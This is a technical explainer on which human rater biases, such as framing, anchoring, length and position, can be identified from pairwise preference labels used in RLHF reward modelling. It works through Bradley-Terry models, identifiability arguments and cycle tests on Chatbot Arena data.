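# Which Human Choice Biases Can Be Identified from Pairwise Preference Data

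## What do pairwise labels record, and what does it mean to identify a bias?

Pairwise preference data record which of two options a person chose as better. Psychologists and economists have modelled such choices since at least the 1920s. Today the data are best known for their use in training chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, called the rater, reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these marks to teach the system what people want.

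Some of raters' mistakes are surely random, but others are systematic, for example because of how a screen presents the answers or because a rater gives too little thought to later consequences. The standard method treats all of them as random. Whether we can find and remove the systematic errors depends on what the labels record and what we assume about the raters.

### Collecting the comparisons

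*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early method of training on pairwise labels, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each request. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfit after a single pass through the data. The team therefore kept all the pairs from each ranking together as one training example.

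Later datasets record more detail. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters judge each pair independently. Each rater used a six-point scale, which ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better" with no option for a tie, and justified the rating in a sentence or two. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three were more than two steps apart. Scales with five or eight points are also common. But Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers have often reduced the strength of preference to a plain "A" or "B" before training on it.

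### From choices to rewards

The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward is a number that stands for how good an option is, by the standard the collector wants the data to reveal. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The same statement is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. In the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds equal the reward difference. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives an even split. (The 73% is agreement with the reward. Two raters who each pick A 73% of the time, independently, agree with each other only about 61% of the time.)

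A reward model is a neural network that reads a request and an answer and outputs a reward. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers their contractors wrote had an average reward of zero.

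A person who behaves as the formula describes is called noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. They err at random, but choose the better option more often the larger its advantage. Papers usually add a sensitivity parameter, β, which multiplies the reward difference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choice is completely random at β = 0, and that as β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option. With a reward difference of 1, the person chooses the better option 62% of the time if β is 0.5 and 88% of the time if β is 2.

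Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that if all we know about people is that their choices are good enough on average, the Boltzmann form is the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that it assumes nothing further about them. That is a reason to start with it when we know nothing about how people err, but psychologists know a fair amount about how human raters err.

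### Noise and bias

Real labels contain noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 59%, not far above chance, where they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, but the results fit the prediction of noisy rationality that people reverse their choices more often when the difference between answers is small.

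Errors of this kind average out. If the true probability of choosing A is 73%, the observed share will typically miss it by about 4.4 percentage points with 100 independent labels and by about 0.44 with 10,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested a learner on 300,000 simulated comparisons in which Bradley–Terry noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted with a slightly looser fit, which the paper speculates more samples would tighten.

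Choices are biased when they depart systematically from the reward the collector wants to measure, and collecting more labels does not remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give a worked example in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Two answers are equally good, so an undisturbed rater picks each half the time. But raters make 20% of the labels under conditions, such as prolonged distress, that raise the chance of picking the more soothing answer by 15 percentage points. That answer's overall share becomes 53%, and a reward model that fits this share exactly gives the answer an advantage of 0.12. More labels would only make the estimate of 53% more precise. The role of distress is a hypothesis that, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has yet demonstrated in preference labelling, but the arithmetic holds for any one-sided error.

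Errors that raters share are different from bias, though people easily confuse the two. In the same paper, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Correlation therefore makes averages far less precise, but does not by itself shift them.

Consistent labels can still be biased. A rater who always picked the answer on the left would make the same choice if shown the same screen again, and two such raters would agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which limits how much noise the labels can contain but gives little information about errors the raters share. Filtering for agreement, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, removes careless labels but leaves any bias common to all the raters.

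The biases that matter most for rating chatbot answers are these:

- Framing is a change in choice caused by the presentation alone, as when a rater favours one answer if the instructions ask which to keep and the other if they ask which to discard.
- Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number or item on a later judgement, as when a rater who has just read a repair quote of $5,000 prefers whichever answer gives an estimate near that figure.
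- Myopia, or short-sightedness, is giving later consequences less weight than one's own considered standard would, as when a rater prefers code that runs at once to code that will still work after the next software update.
- Confirmation bias is a tilt towards whatever fits an existing belief, as when a rater who is sure that a supplement works checks the sceptical answer's evidence harder than the favourable one's.

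The list also includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It may arise, for example, when raters compare answers to a question about investing.

### An equation with room for bias

A noisily rational rater can be inattentive, but never picks the worse option more than half the time. No β of zero or above produces that. A bias strong enough to turn the majority therefore needs a further term:

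log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (reward of A − reward of B)

The default term, η, is a push towards one option that does not come from the reward difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the equation in this form. With η = 0 and β = 1, the equation reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Xing motivates the general equation with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of gathering information. For a rater who balances these optimally, the log-odds have two parts. One is the payoff difference divided by the cost of information, so choices track payoffs closely when information is easy to get. The other is a constant that reflects how often the rater picks each option overall. Xing describes the general equation as "motivated by rather than derived from" this result, because η must also include the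 effects of order, format and salience. The equation holds exactly only for choice probabilities conditional on the true facts about the pair, and only when the rater's best policy leaves both choices possible. Otherwise it is a convenient approximation.

Each symbol can represent several things. A high β may mean that the rater is expert or careful, or that the difference is easy to see. β also varies a good deal between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference, and sensitivity (β) ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. The default term may reflect a habit of picking the first answer, a prior expectation about which answer is better, or a liking for a familiar layout.

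Framing and anchoring fit the equation most naturally as an η that changes with the presentation or the previous item, though either could also alter β. Myopia and confirmation bias are harder to fit. A short-sighted rater, for example, applies a different reward difference from the one the collector has in mind. We can still write the discrepancy as an η, but it then varies with the content of the answers, as a preference would.

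### When the data fix the answer

Suppose that raters choose answer A over answer B 52.5% of the time, and that there are so many labels that nobody doubts the figure. The log-odds are 0.1. At least four accounts of the raters produce exactly this number:

| Account | Reward of A − reward of B | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are nearly equal | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
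| The answers are equal, and something nudges raters to A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B is better, and a strong push favours A | −1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Xing describes the first two rows as "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A developer would want to handle them very differently, since the second might involve a fluent answer containing a dangerous mistake. The Bradley–Terry model treats all four rows as "hard because close".

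In econometrics, two explanations are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all possible data, and a model is identifiable if no two distinct explanations in it are equivalent (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008, *Identification*). Unlimited data of the given kind would then rule out all but one explanation. The four rows are observationally equivalent, so the model that contains them is not identifiable from this one share. Xing proves that adding more pairs of the same sort does not generally help.

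A single quantity can be identifiable even when the whole model is not, provided that every explanation predicting the same choice probabilities gives it the same value. In the Bradley–Terry model, reward differences are identifiable for a fixed β, although the rewards themselves are determined only up to a constant. The sensitivity β is not identifiable, because doubling it and halving every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that estimating β requires a calibration task with known rewards. Setting β to 1, as most reward models do, only chooses the units of reward, which is harmless as long as β is the same everywhere.

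Assumptions can also rule out some possibilities without leaving only one. If we assume that η is between −0.05 and 0.05, we can exclude the last two rows, and A must be the better answer. We still can't tell how much better, because β isn't fixed. So any claim that a bias "is identifiable" is incomplete without the data and assumptions it depends on.

### Detecting, measuring and correcting

Detecting a bias means showing that the choices are incompatible with unbiased raters. Measuring it means estimating its size, and correcting it means recovering the reward that the choices would have revealed without it. It can be possible to do one of these without the others, as the example of display order shows.

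Suppose raters pick A 77% of the time when it appears first and 69% when it appears second, with the order assigned at random. If the gap exceeds sampling error, we have detected an effect of order on choice. To measure the effect, we convert the shares to log-odds, about 1.2 and 0.8. If the push towards the first answer, η, is equally strong in both arrangements and β does not change, then η is half the difference, or 0.2. The average, 1.0, is β times the reward difference. Using that average as the corrected value also requires the uncontroversial assumption that appearing first does not make an answer better.

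Unless answers are randomly assigned to positions, even detecting a position bias is uncertain. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier Nvidia release, found a difference of 5.1% between the two positions and suggested that the answer read later may leave a stronger impression. Wang and colleagues found that labels in the successor dataset also slightly favored one position, and noted that this could come from the raters or from stronger models appearing more often in that position.

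A preference for short answers is harder to identify. Xing observes that if it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of every concise answer, Bradley–Terry scores can include it without any misfit. An experiment that varied only length could measure it. Users may well want brevity, so deciding whether to subtract the effect requires a normative assumption about what counts as an error, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

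Some methods correct for bias without estimating η. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each label is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers β for the labels more likely to be biased so that they count for less. The method still depends on a normative assumption about which answer is biased, which now comes from the language model.

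### What a dataset holds besides the choice

Progress on these three aims depends heavily on what the collector recorded. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the RLHF datasets open to outside analysis typically contain the request, the two answers and the label. They often include timestamps, sometimes include rater identities, and usually omit facts such as the rater's workload, breaks and earlier material seen. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no openly released model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

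Display order matters most for framing, and it is useful only if the dataset keeps the original positions and the collector randomised them. Rater identity lets an analyst estimate a separate η or β for each person if each has given enough labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset with 3,603 raters in five countries and a median of 67 comparisons per rater, which is probably enough to detect a strong habit in one person but not a subtle one.

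Records of when and in what order people voted can help identify anchoring and fatigue. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. The 33,000 conversations released by its operator, LMSYS (2023), include an anonymised user ID and a timestamp for each vote. The 140,000 conversations released by LMArena (2025) include a session ID and each vote's position in its session. About 70% of the votes in the LMArena release are the first in their session, so only the remaining 30% can be used to study the effect of earlier items. The site also gives the winning answer from each round to the next pair of chatbots as context, so later votes differ from earlier ones both in what the chatbots wrote and in what the voter had just read.

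Repeated items separate noise from stable judgement, as in the three-day retest, and a repeat with the order or wording changed can show whether that change affects the choice. Repeats are rare because each one costs as much as a new comparison. Ties, strength of preference and written reasons also add information when the dataset retains them. Response times might too, but labelling platforms typically log them and seldom release them.

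Most of these records are passive data, meaning labels collected without deliberately varying how the comparison appeared to the rater. Analysts can use timestamps or rater IDs to look for patterns, but the patterns can have causes other than a bias. For example, a rater's choices may drift over an afternoon because the rater is tired or because the requests change.

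## Why can more labels not separate what raters value from how they err?

More labels give more precise estimates of how often raters choose one answer over another. But even if we knew these rates exactly for every pair of answers, we would see only the joint result of two unknowns, what the rater values and how the rater gets from those values to a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that if we assume nothing about how people err, no amount of behaviour puts any limit on what they value. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations does not help, which is more surprising and more open to dispute.

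### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A policy specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all the person's skill, haste and bias. The behaviour we see is the result of applying the planner to the reward function.

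Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward, and any split that reproduces the policy fits the evidence perfectly.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. This planner is absurd as a model of human psychology, but behaviour can't rule it out, because a planner specifies what a person would do under every possible reward and we only see what they do under the one they have.

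The same paper gives a less absurd example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably lacks those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each can be paired with a believable way of thinking that leads to the same call.

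Some ambiguity in inferred rewards was already known. The arbitrary zero point is harmless, and observing optimal behaviour in more environments can resolve much of the ambiguity that remains after observing one. An unknown planner is a worse problem because new environments may not help. It also makes acting on the inferred reward risky. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the evidence. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result.

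### Why simplicity does not settle it

Three planner–reward pairs fit any person whatsoever:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The person wants nothing and just follows the policy.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else. The person never errs.
- An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards reversed in sign. The person errs every single time.

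Scientists usually deal with contrived hypotheses like these by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Any pair that fits also gives us the policy, since we need only run the planner on the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. But a few lines of code convert the policy into any of the three pairs above, so they are at most slightly more complex than the policy. All three are therefore within a small constant of the simplest explanation there is. (The constant depends on the programming language. A language rigged to give the right answer a very short name would break the argument, but ordinary languages need only short programs for these conversions.)

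The same reasoning applies to reversed rewards. If we flip the sign of every reward in the pair that correctly describes the person, and have the planner flip it back before it proceeds, the behaviour is identical and the description is almost the same length. If the two descriptions differ by five bits, a prior that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit favours the shorter one by 32 to 1. No evidence can change that ratio, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

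Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but could not prove, that the sensible explanation of a person is much more complex than the three degenerate ones. They give three reasons. A sensible explanation must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also contains judgements about rationality on which people differ. Finally, a very long search has produced no simple method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

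These reasons are much weaker than the proofs. If people really do choose by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, that explanation can be complicated and still be the simplest way to produce their complicated behaviour. A search for the shortest program would then find the sensible pair first and reach the degenerate ones only by adding to it. The same difficulty seems to arise in physics. We could describe the universe by ordinary laws and initial conditions, or by an empty void and a "law" that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

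I think the comparison with physics breaks down at one point, however.

Two planner–reward pairs can agree about all behaviour and still imply opposite actions for an assistant. This differs from physics, where two theories that agree about every possible circumstance are interchangeable for most purposes. The conjecture remains open, but the result about reversed rewards does not depend on it.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent planner as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that similar constructions would also meet that requirement.

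### Three answers and four explanations

For pairwise labels, Xing proves a counterpart using the equation from the previous section, log-odds = η + β × (reward difference). Propose any rewards you like, and any β of zero or above for each pair. Then set

η = observed log-odds − β × (proposed reward difference)

and the equation reproduces the data exactly.

Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 2. With β fixed at 1, all of these explanations fit:

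| Explanation | Rewards of A, B, C | η for A over B | η for B over C | η for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters have no bias | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raters overrate long answers, and only A is long | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The answers are equally good | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The true order is the reverse | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The best answer is A in the first row, B in the second and C in the last. A million more labels would confirm the 73%, 73% and 88% but would not show which row is correct, because η, β and the reward difference affect a label only through the log-odds. Each comparison therefore gives us one equation in three unknowns, however often we repeat it.

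The first row corresponds most closely to the greedy planner, and the third to the indifferent one. A β of −1 would produce the last row directly, as an anti-greedy planner would. Xing's equation does not allow a negative β, but η can produce the same row. The simplest row is the first, which needs no η. It is the Bradley–Terry model, which counts every bias the raters share as part of what they value.

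Watching people learn from experience can leave the same ambiguity. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and updates their beliefs after each result. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time then appear to succeed 80% and 70% of the time. Now consider an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and chooses by the same rule, but whose options really do succeed 80% and 70% of the time. The two users' choices have exactly the same probabilities at every step, so an observer who sees only the choices learns nothing about which user they are watching. The proof covers only fixed misperceptions, not those that depend on what the user already believes.

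### A bonus that leaves no trace

An η chosen separately for each pair may look like cheating. But the second row of the table needs only one extra number, a bonus of 1.5 for being long, and it is the kind of bias we might really expect. Write b for the bonus that raters add to an answer because of its length, or perhaps its confident tone. Then η is the difference between the two bonuses, and the equation becomes

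log-odds of choosing A = (β × reward of A + b of A) − (β × reward of B + b of B)

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which each answer's score is β times its reward plus its bonus. If β is constant, the model fits perfectly, so no test of fit can detect the bonus, including the test for cycles in the next section. When the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly and β is 1, any rival set of rewards can produce the same scores with the right bonuses. Each bonus is the fitted score minus the proposed reward. For the reversed order in the last row, the bonuses are 2, 0 and −2.

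Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, checked this on language models that judge pairs of answers. They fitted a quality score for every answer and a coefficient for elaborate wording, then varied the coefficient and refitted the quality scores each time. In all 48 sets of comparisons, the fit to the data stayed the same to four decimal places. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 made no difference. The data did identify the judges' preference for the first or second position, because each pair appeared in both orders, whereas each answer's wording never changed. Xu and colleagues note that the underlying impossibility was already known in psychometrics, and that people who correct for such biases often report the result as though they had estimated it from the data.

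Knowing who made each choice only partly helps. Suppose two raters compare the same long and short answers, and the log-odds of choosing the long one are 1.5 for the first rater and 0.5 for the second. If they share one underlying standard and have the same β, the first rater's bias towards length is greater by 1. But the log-odds would be the same whether the long answer were better by 1 and the biases were 0.5 and −0.5, or it were no better and the biases were 1.5 and 0.5. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove more generally in *BA-DPO* that if enough comparisons link the raters to one another, the votes determine every difference between raters' biases but not the average bias.

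That average can be large. In MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 identified raters, Ferrara and colleagues found that when one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). All or none of that preference could be bias, since longer answers may contain more of what people need.

Numerical ratings have a similar problem. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) models reviewers whose ratings depend partly on ideology, and proves that if two items have different slants, the same ratings are consistent with either item having higher quality. To determine which is better, we need to know which reviewers are neutral.

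### Which restrictions restore identification

All these results leave at least part of the raters' error unrestricted. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern an observer who learns the reward and the model of behaviour together, from a single stream of data. When Ng and Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and could then describe which rewards remained possible. Several weaker restrictions also shrink the table of explanations:

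- If η is zero and β is constant, only the first row survives. The labels then fix the rewards up to their zero point and units.
- If η is zero but β can differ between pairs, the labels fix the order but not the distances. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0, with β at 0.11 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 0.2 for A against C. No β of zero or above can put B ahead of A.
- If η is the same for every pair, such as a constant push towards the answer shown first, the labels can reveal it. Suppose A always appears before B and C, B always appears before C, and the log-odds are 1.2, 1.2 and 2.2. With β constant, the first two figures together contain the push twice and the third contains it once, so it must be 1.2 + 1.2 − 2.2 = 0.2.
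- If we know some of the rewards, we can read the bias off those pairs. Suppose experts have established that A and B are equally good. With β at 1, the log-odds of 1 between them must then be A's bonus for length. If C, like B, gets no bonus, the corrected rewards are 1, 1 and 0.

Economists use the last approach too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models of choice over time are likewise unidentified without restrictions. Its example is a player serving in a game, who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Analysts can treat that reward as known and so infer the server's beliefs, given some reasonable restrictions on the form of those beliefs. Extra information about single answers can help in a similar way. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that when rewards vary around an average, pairwise labels do not identify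 both the average and the spread. Adding the probabilities that each answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds identifies both.

Another option is to assume that quality is unrelated to the suspect feature, such as length, so that any tendency for longer answers to win counts as bias. Xu and colleagues show that a standard statistical correction makes this assumption implicitly, through its prior. The correction worked well on test sets in which they had assigned elaborate wording independently of quality. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, it increased the share of truly best answers found from 50% to 82%. On a collection of real summaries with human quality scores, where longer summaries tended to score higher, the same kind of correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%. That drop is a failure only if the people who scored the summaries were right to favour the longer ones.

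### Why the choice is normative

Labels can rule out some restrictions. For example, if η is zero and β is constant, the log-odds must add up across comparisons, as 1 and 1 add up to 2 in the table. But all four rows pass that check, because they predict the same data. Choosing among them means deciding whether a liking for long answers is a mistake or part of what makes an answer good. The extra explanation may be worth having for someone learning a subject, but it probably isn't for someone checking a dose in an emergency.

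Even β, which looks like a fact about attention, depends on such a decision, because we can't measure it until someone has defined the reward. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, the task defined the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Ferrara and colleagues make the same point about a practical problem. To train a chatbot on biased votes, they must choose a value for the average bias. One option, or anchor, keeps the suspect feature as common as it was before preference training. Another aims for a chosen rate, such as half of all answers. They write that "which anchor is right is a normative decision" and that the labels do not determine it.

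### Agreement about mistakes

People judge one another's mistakes every day, and they often agree. If a rater always picks the left-hand answer, hardly anyone would conclude that the rater prefers answers because they are on the left. If people can easily tell errors from preferences, the impossibility theorem may seem too strong.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people agree, but they don't think this refutes the theorem. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people who reach the same verdict from the same behaviour must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. Studying where people agree could therefore help identify those assumptions. The hope is that a few of them, plus enough data, would determine the rest. Some researchers have tried assuming that people are close to noisily rational and using data to learn how they deviate from that model. A later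 section examines the results.

Nearly everyone agrees that the effect of display position is an error, but there is much less agreement about the effect of length. Experts and laypeople also disagree about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people differed over which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also change how people judge their own values. Asking raters to flag their own errors would therefore produce more judgements with their own biases.

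People can also agree that a bias exists without knowing much about its size. Even if everyone accepts that raters overrate long answers, the bonus in the three-answer example could be 0.1 or 1.5, and A is the best answer in only one of those cases. Agreement about a particular case is more useful. If people accept that A and B are equally good, the bonus must be 1, and we can apply it to other pairs if we also assume that it is the same size there.

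## Which patterns in the labels show that raters are not merely noisy?

We can't identify which of many possible biases raters have from labels alone, but we can sometimes rule out the simplest model, in which η is zero and β is constant. Under that model, Bradley–Terry holds exactly, so the log-odds of preferring A to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C. If they don't, Bradley–Terry errors alone don't explain the raters' choices. But several quite different things can cause this mismatch, and some serious biases don't cause it.

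### The cycle test

A loop is a series of comparisons that ends where it began, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. In the Bradley–Terry model each log-odds is a difference between two rewards, so the log-odds around this loop add up to

(reward of A − reward of B) + (reward of B − reward of C) + (reward of C − reward of A) = 0

Every reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the log-odds sum to zero, and the same holds for longer loops. Xing also proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of rewards reproduces all of them exactly. To find these rewards, we set one answer's reward to zero and compute each other answer's reward by adding up the log-odds along any chain of comparisons that connects the two. Every chain gives the same result because the loop sums are zero.

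The three answers in the previous section pass this test. The log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Going back from C to A reverses the sign of the last figure, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If raters had instead chosen A over C only 73% of the time, as often as they chose A over B and B over C, the sum would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. These choices would still rank A above B and B above C, but no set of rewards would fit them, because if A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, A's must be 2 higher than C's.

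*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces this condition to a 1955 paper by Good. It also gives an equivalent form due to Luce and Suppes, in which the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" and its reverse must be equally likely in one round of the three comparisons. In the failing loop above, their probabilities are 14% and 5%.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) sets out weaker conditions that psychologists have tested more often. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. The moderate version requires A's share of choices against C to be at least the smaller of the other two shares, and the strong version requires it to be at least the larger. Shares of 73% for all three pairs meet all three conditions but fail the cycle test.

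If β varies between pairs, the loop sums will generally not be zero. But as long as η is zero, a varying β cannot produce a majority cycle, in which most raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because a non-negative β never makes most raters choose the worse answer. A majority cycle in a large dataset must therefore have another cause.

The cycle test also assumes a particular shape for random error. In Thurstone's model, an older alternative to Bradley–Terry, errors follow a normal curve. If A is one standard deviation above B and B is one above C, raters choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C 98%. The sum of the log-odds around the cycle then differs from zero by about 0.4, even though these raters are merely noisy.

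### Allowing for chance

The observed log-odds around a loop almost never sum to exactly zero. With 100 labels for each pair and shares near 73%, the standard error is about 0.23 for each log-odds and 0.39 for the sum around a loop of three. A loop sum of 1 would be hard to attribute to chance if we tested only that loop. But in a dataset with hundreds of loops, some will have sums that large by chance, so statisticians test all the loops jointly.

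*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops joint tests for outcomes measured on a scale, such as winning margins, and discusses an extension to plain choices. Each test fits the best set of scores and compares the remaining misfit with what chance would produce. The number of independent loops is the number of pairs compared, minus the number of items, plus one. If there are no loops, the scores fit perfectly whatever the raters did, so no test of this kind can detect anything.

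Preference datasets often lack suitable loops of comparisons. If each request has only two answers, the answers to it cannot form a loop. Rankings such as those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT do contain loops, but each ranking is consistent by construction, because a rater who puts answers in order cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Where suitable loops exist, testing does not require an excessive amount of data. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) finds that the model can be tested under conditions similar to those for estimating its rewards.

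### How the second-best answer can come first

A failed cycle test can have practical consequences even when most raters are right about every pair. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default term. Suppose that B and C follow the same method line by line, so that C's mistake stands out when the two appear side by side. A uses a different method, which makes it harder to compare with either. Setting the free scale in Xing's example to 0.4 gives these figures:

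| Comparison | Reward difference | β | Raters who choose the better answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |

The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no rewards can reproduce them. If raters see each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore wrongly ranks B first, and collecting more labels would not correct the order. With equal frequencies, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows each answer's average share of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 64% because its large margin over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to A.

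A 60% share on its own could mean that two answers are close or that the difference between them is hidden. We can infer a little more from the loop. If η is zero, the majorities put the answers in the order A, B, C, so the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences and must be the largest. Yet raters barely favour A over C. Their sensitivity to that difference must be less than a fifth of their sensitivity to the difference between B and C, so at least part of A's advantage over C is hidden. The comparison between A and B remains ambiguous. This inference depends on η being zero, because rewards of 2.4, 2 and 0, with a β of 1 throughout and a push of 2 towards C whenever C is compared with A, would fit the labels equally well.

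Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the target of standard training is the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often they appear in the data. When the real probabilities follow a Bradley–Terry model, training with enough data and a flexible enough reward model recovers them for the pairs that raters compared. Otherwise the result is a compromise that depends on the collector's choice of pairs. If the same raters in Xing's example, with the same choice probabilities, compared A with B three times as often as the other pairs, the fitted rewards would be about 1.14 for A and 0.95 for B, which is the right order.

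The training procedure does not reveal these patterns. Luo and Liu (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* that a fitted ranking always exists as long as the comparisons connect all the items, even if the outcomes are random. In one of their examples, sixteen comparisons among five items give a ranking that accounts for 86% of the variation in outcomes. When they reverse some of the outcomes to form several cycles, the method still produces a ranking, with item C at the top, but it accounts for only 6% of the variation. Random outcomes would give at least that percentage about 90% of the time.

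### A small misfit in Chatbot Arena

Xing ran the cycle test on 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. The items are 64 chatbots rather than individual answers, so "A over B" means a visitor preferred chatbot A's answer to chatbot B's on some request. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the votes, kept only pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and used the largest group of chatbots connected by those pairs. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots, with 43 independent loops.

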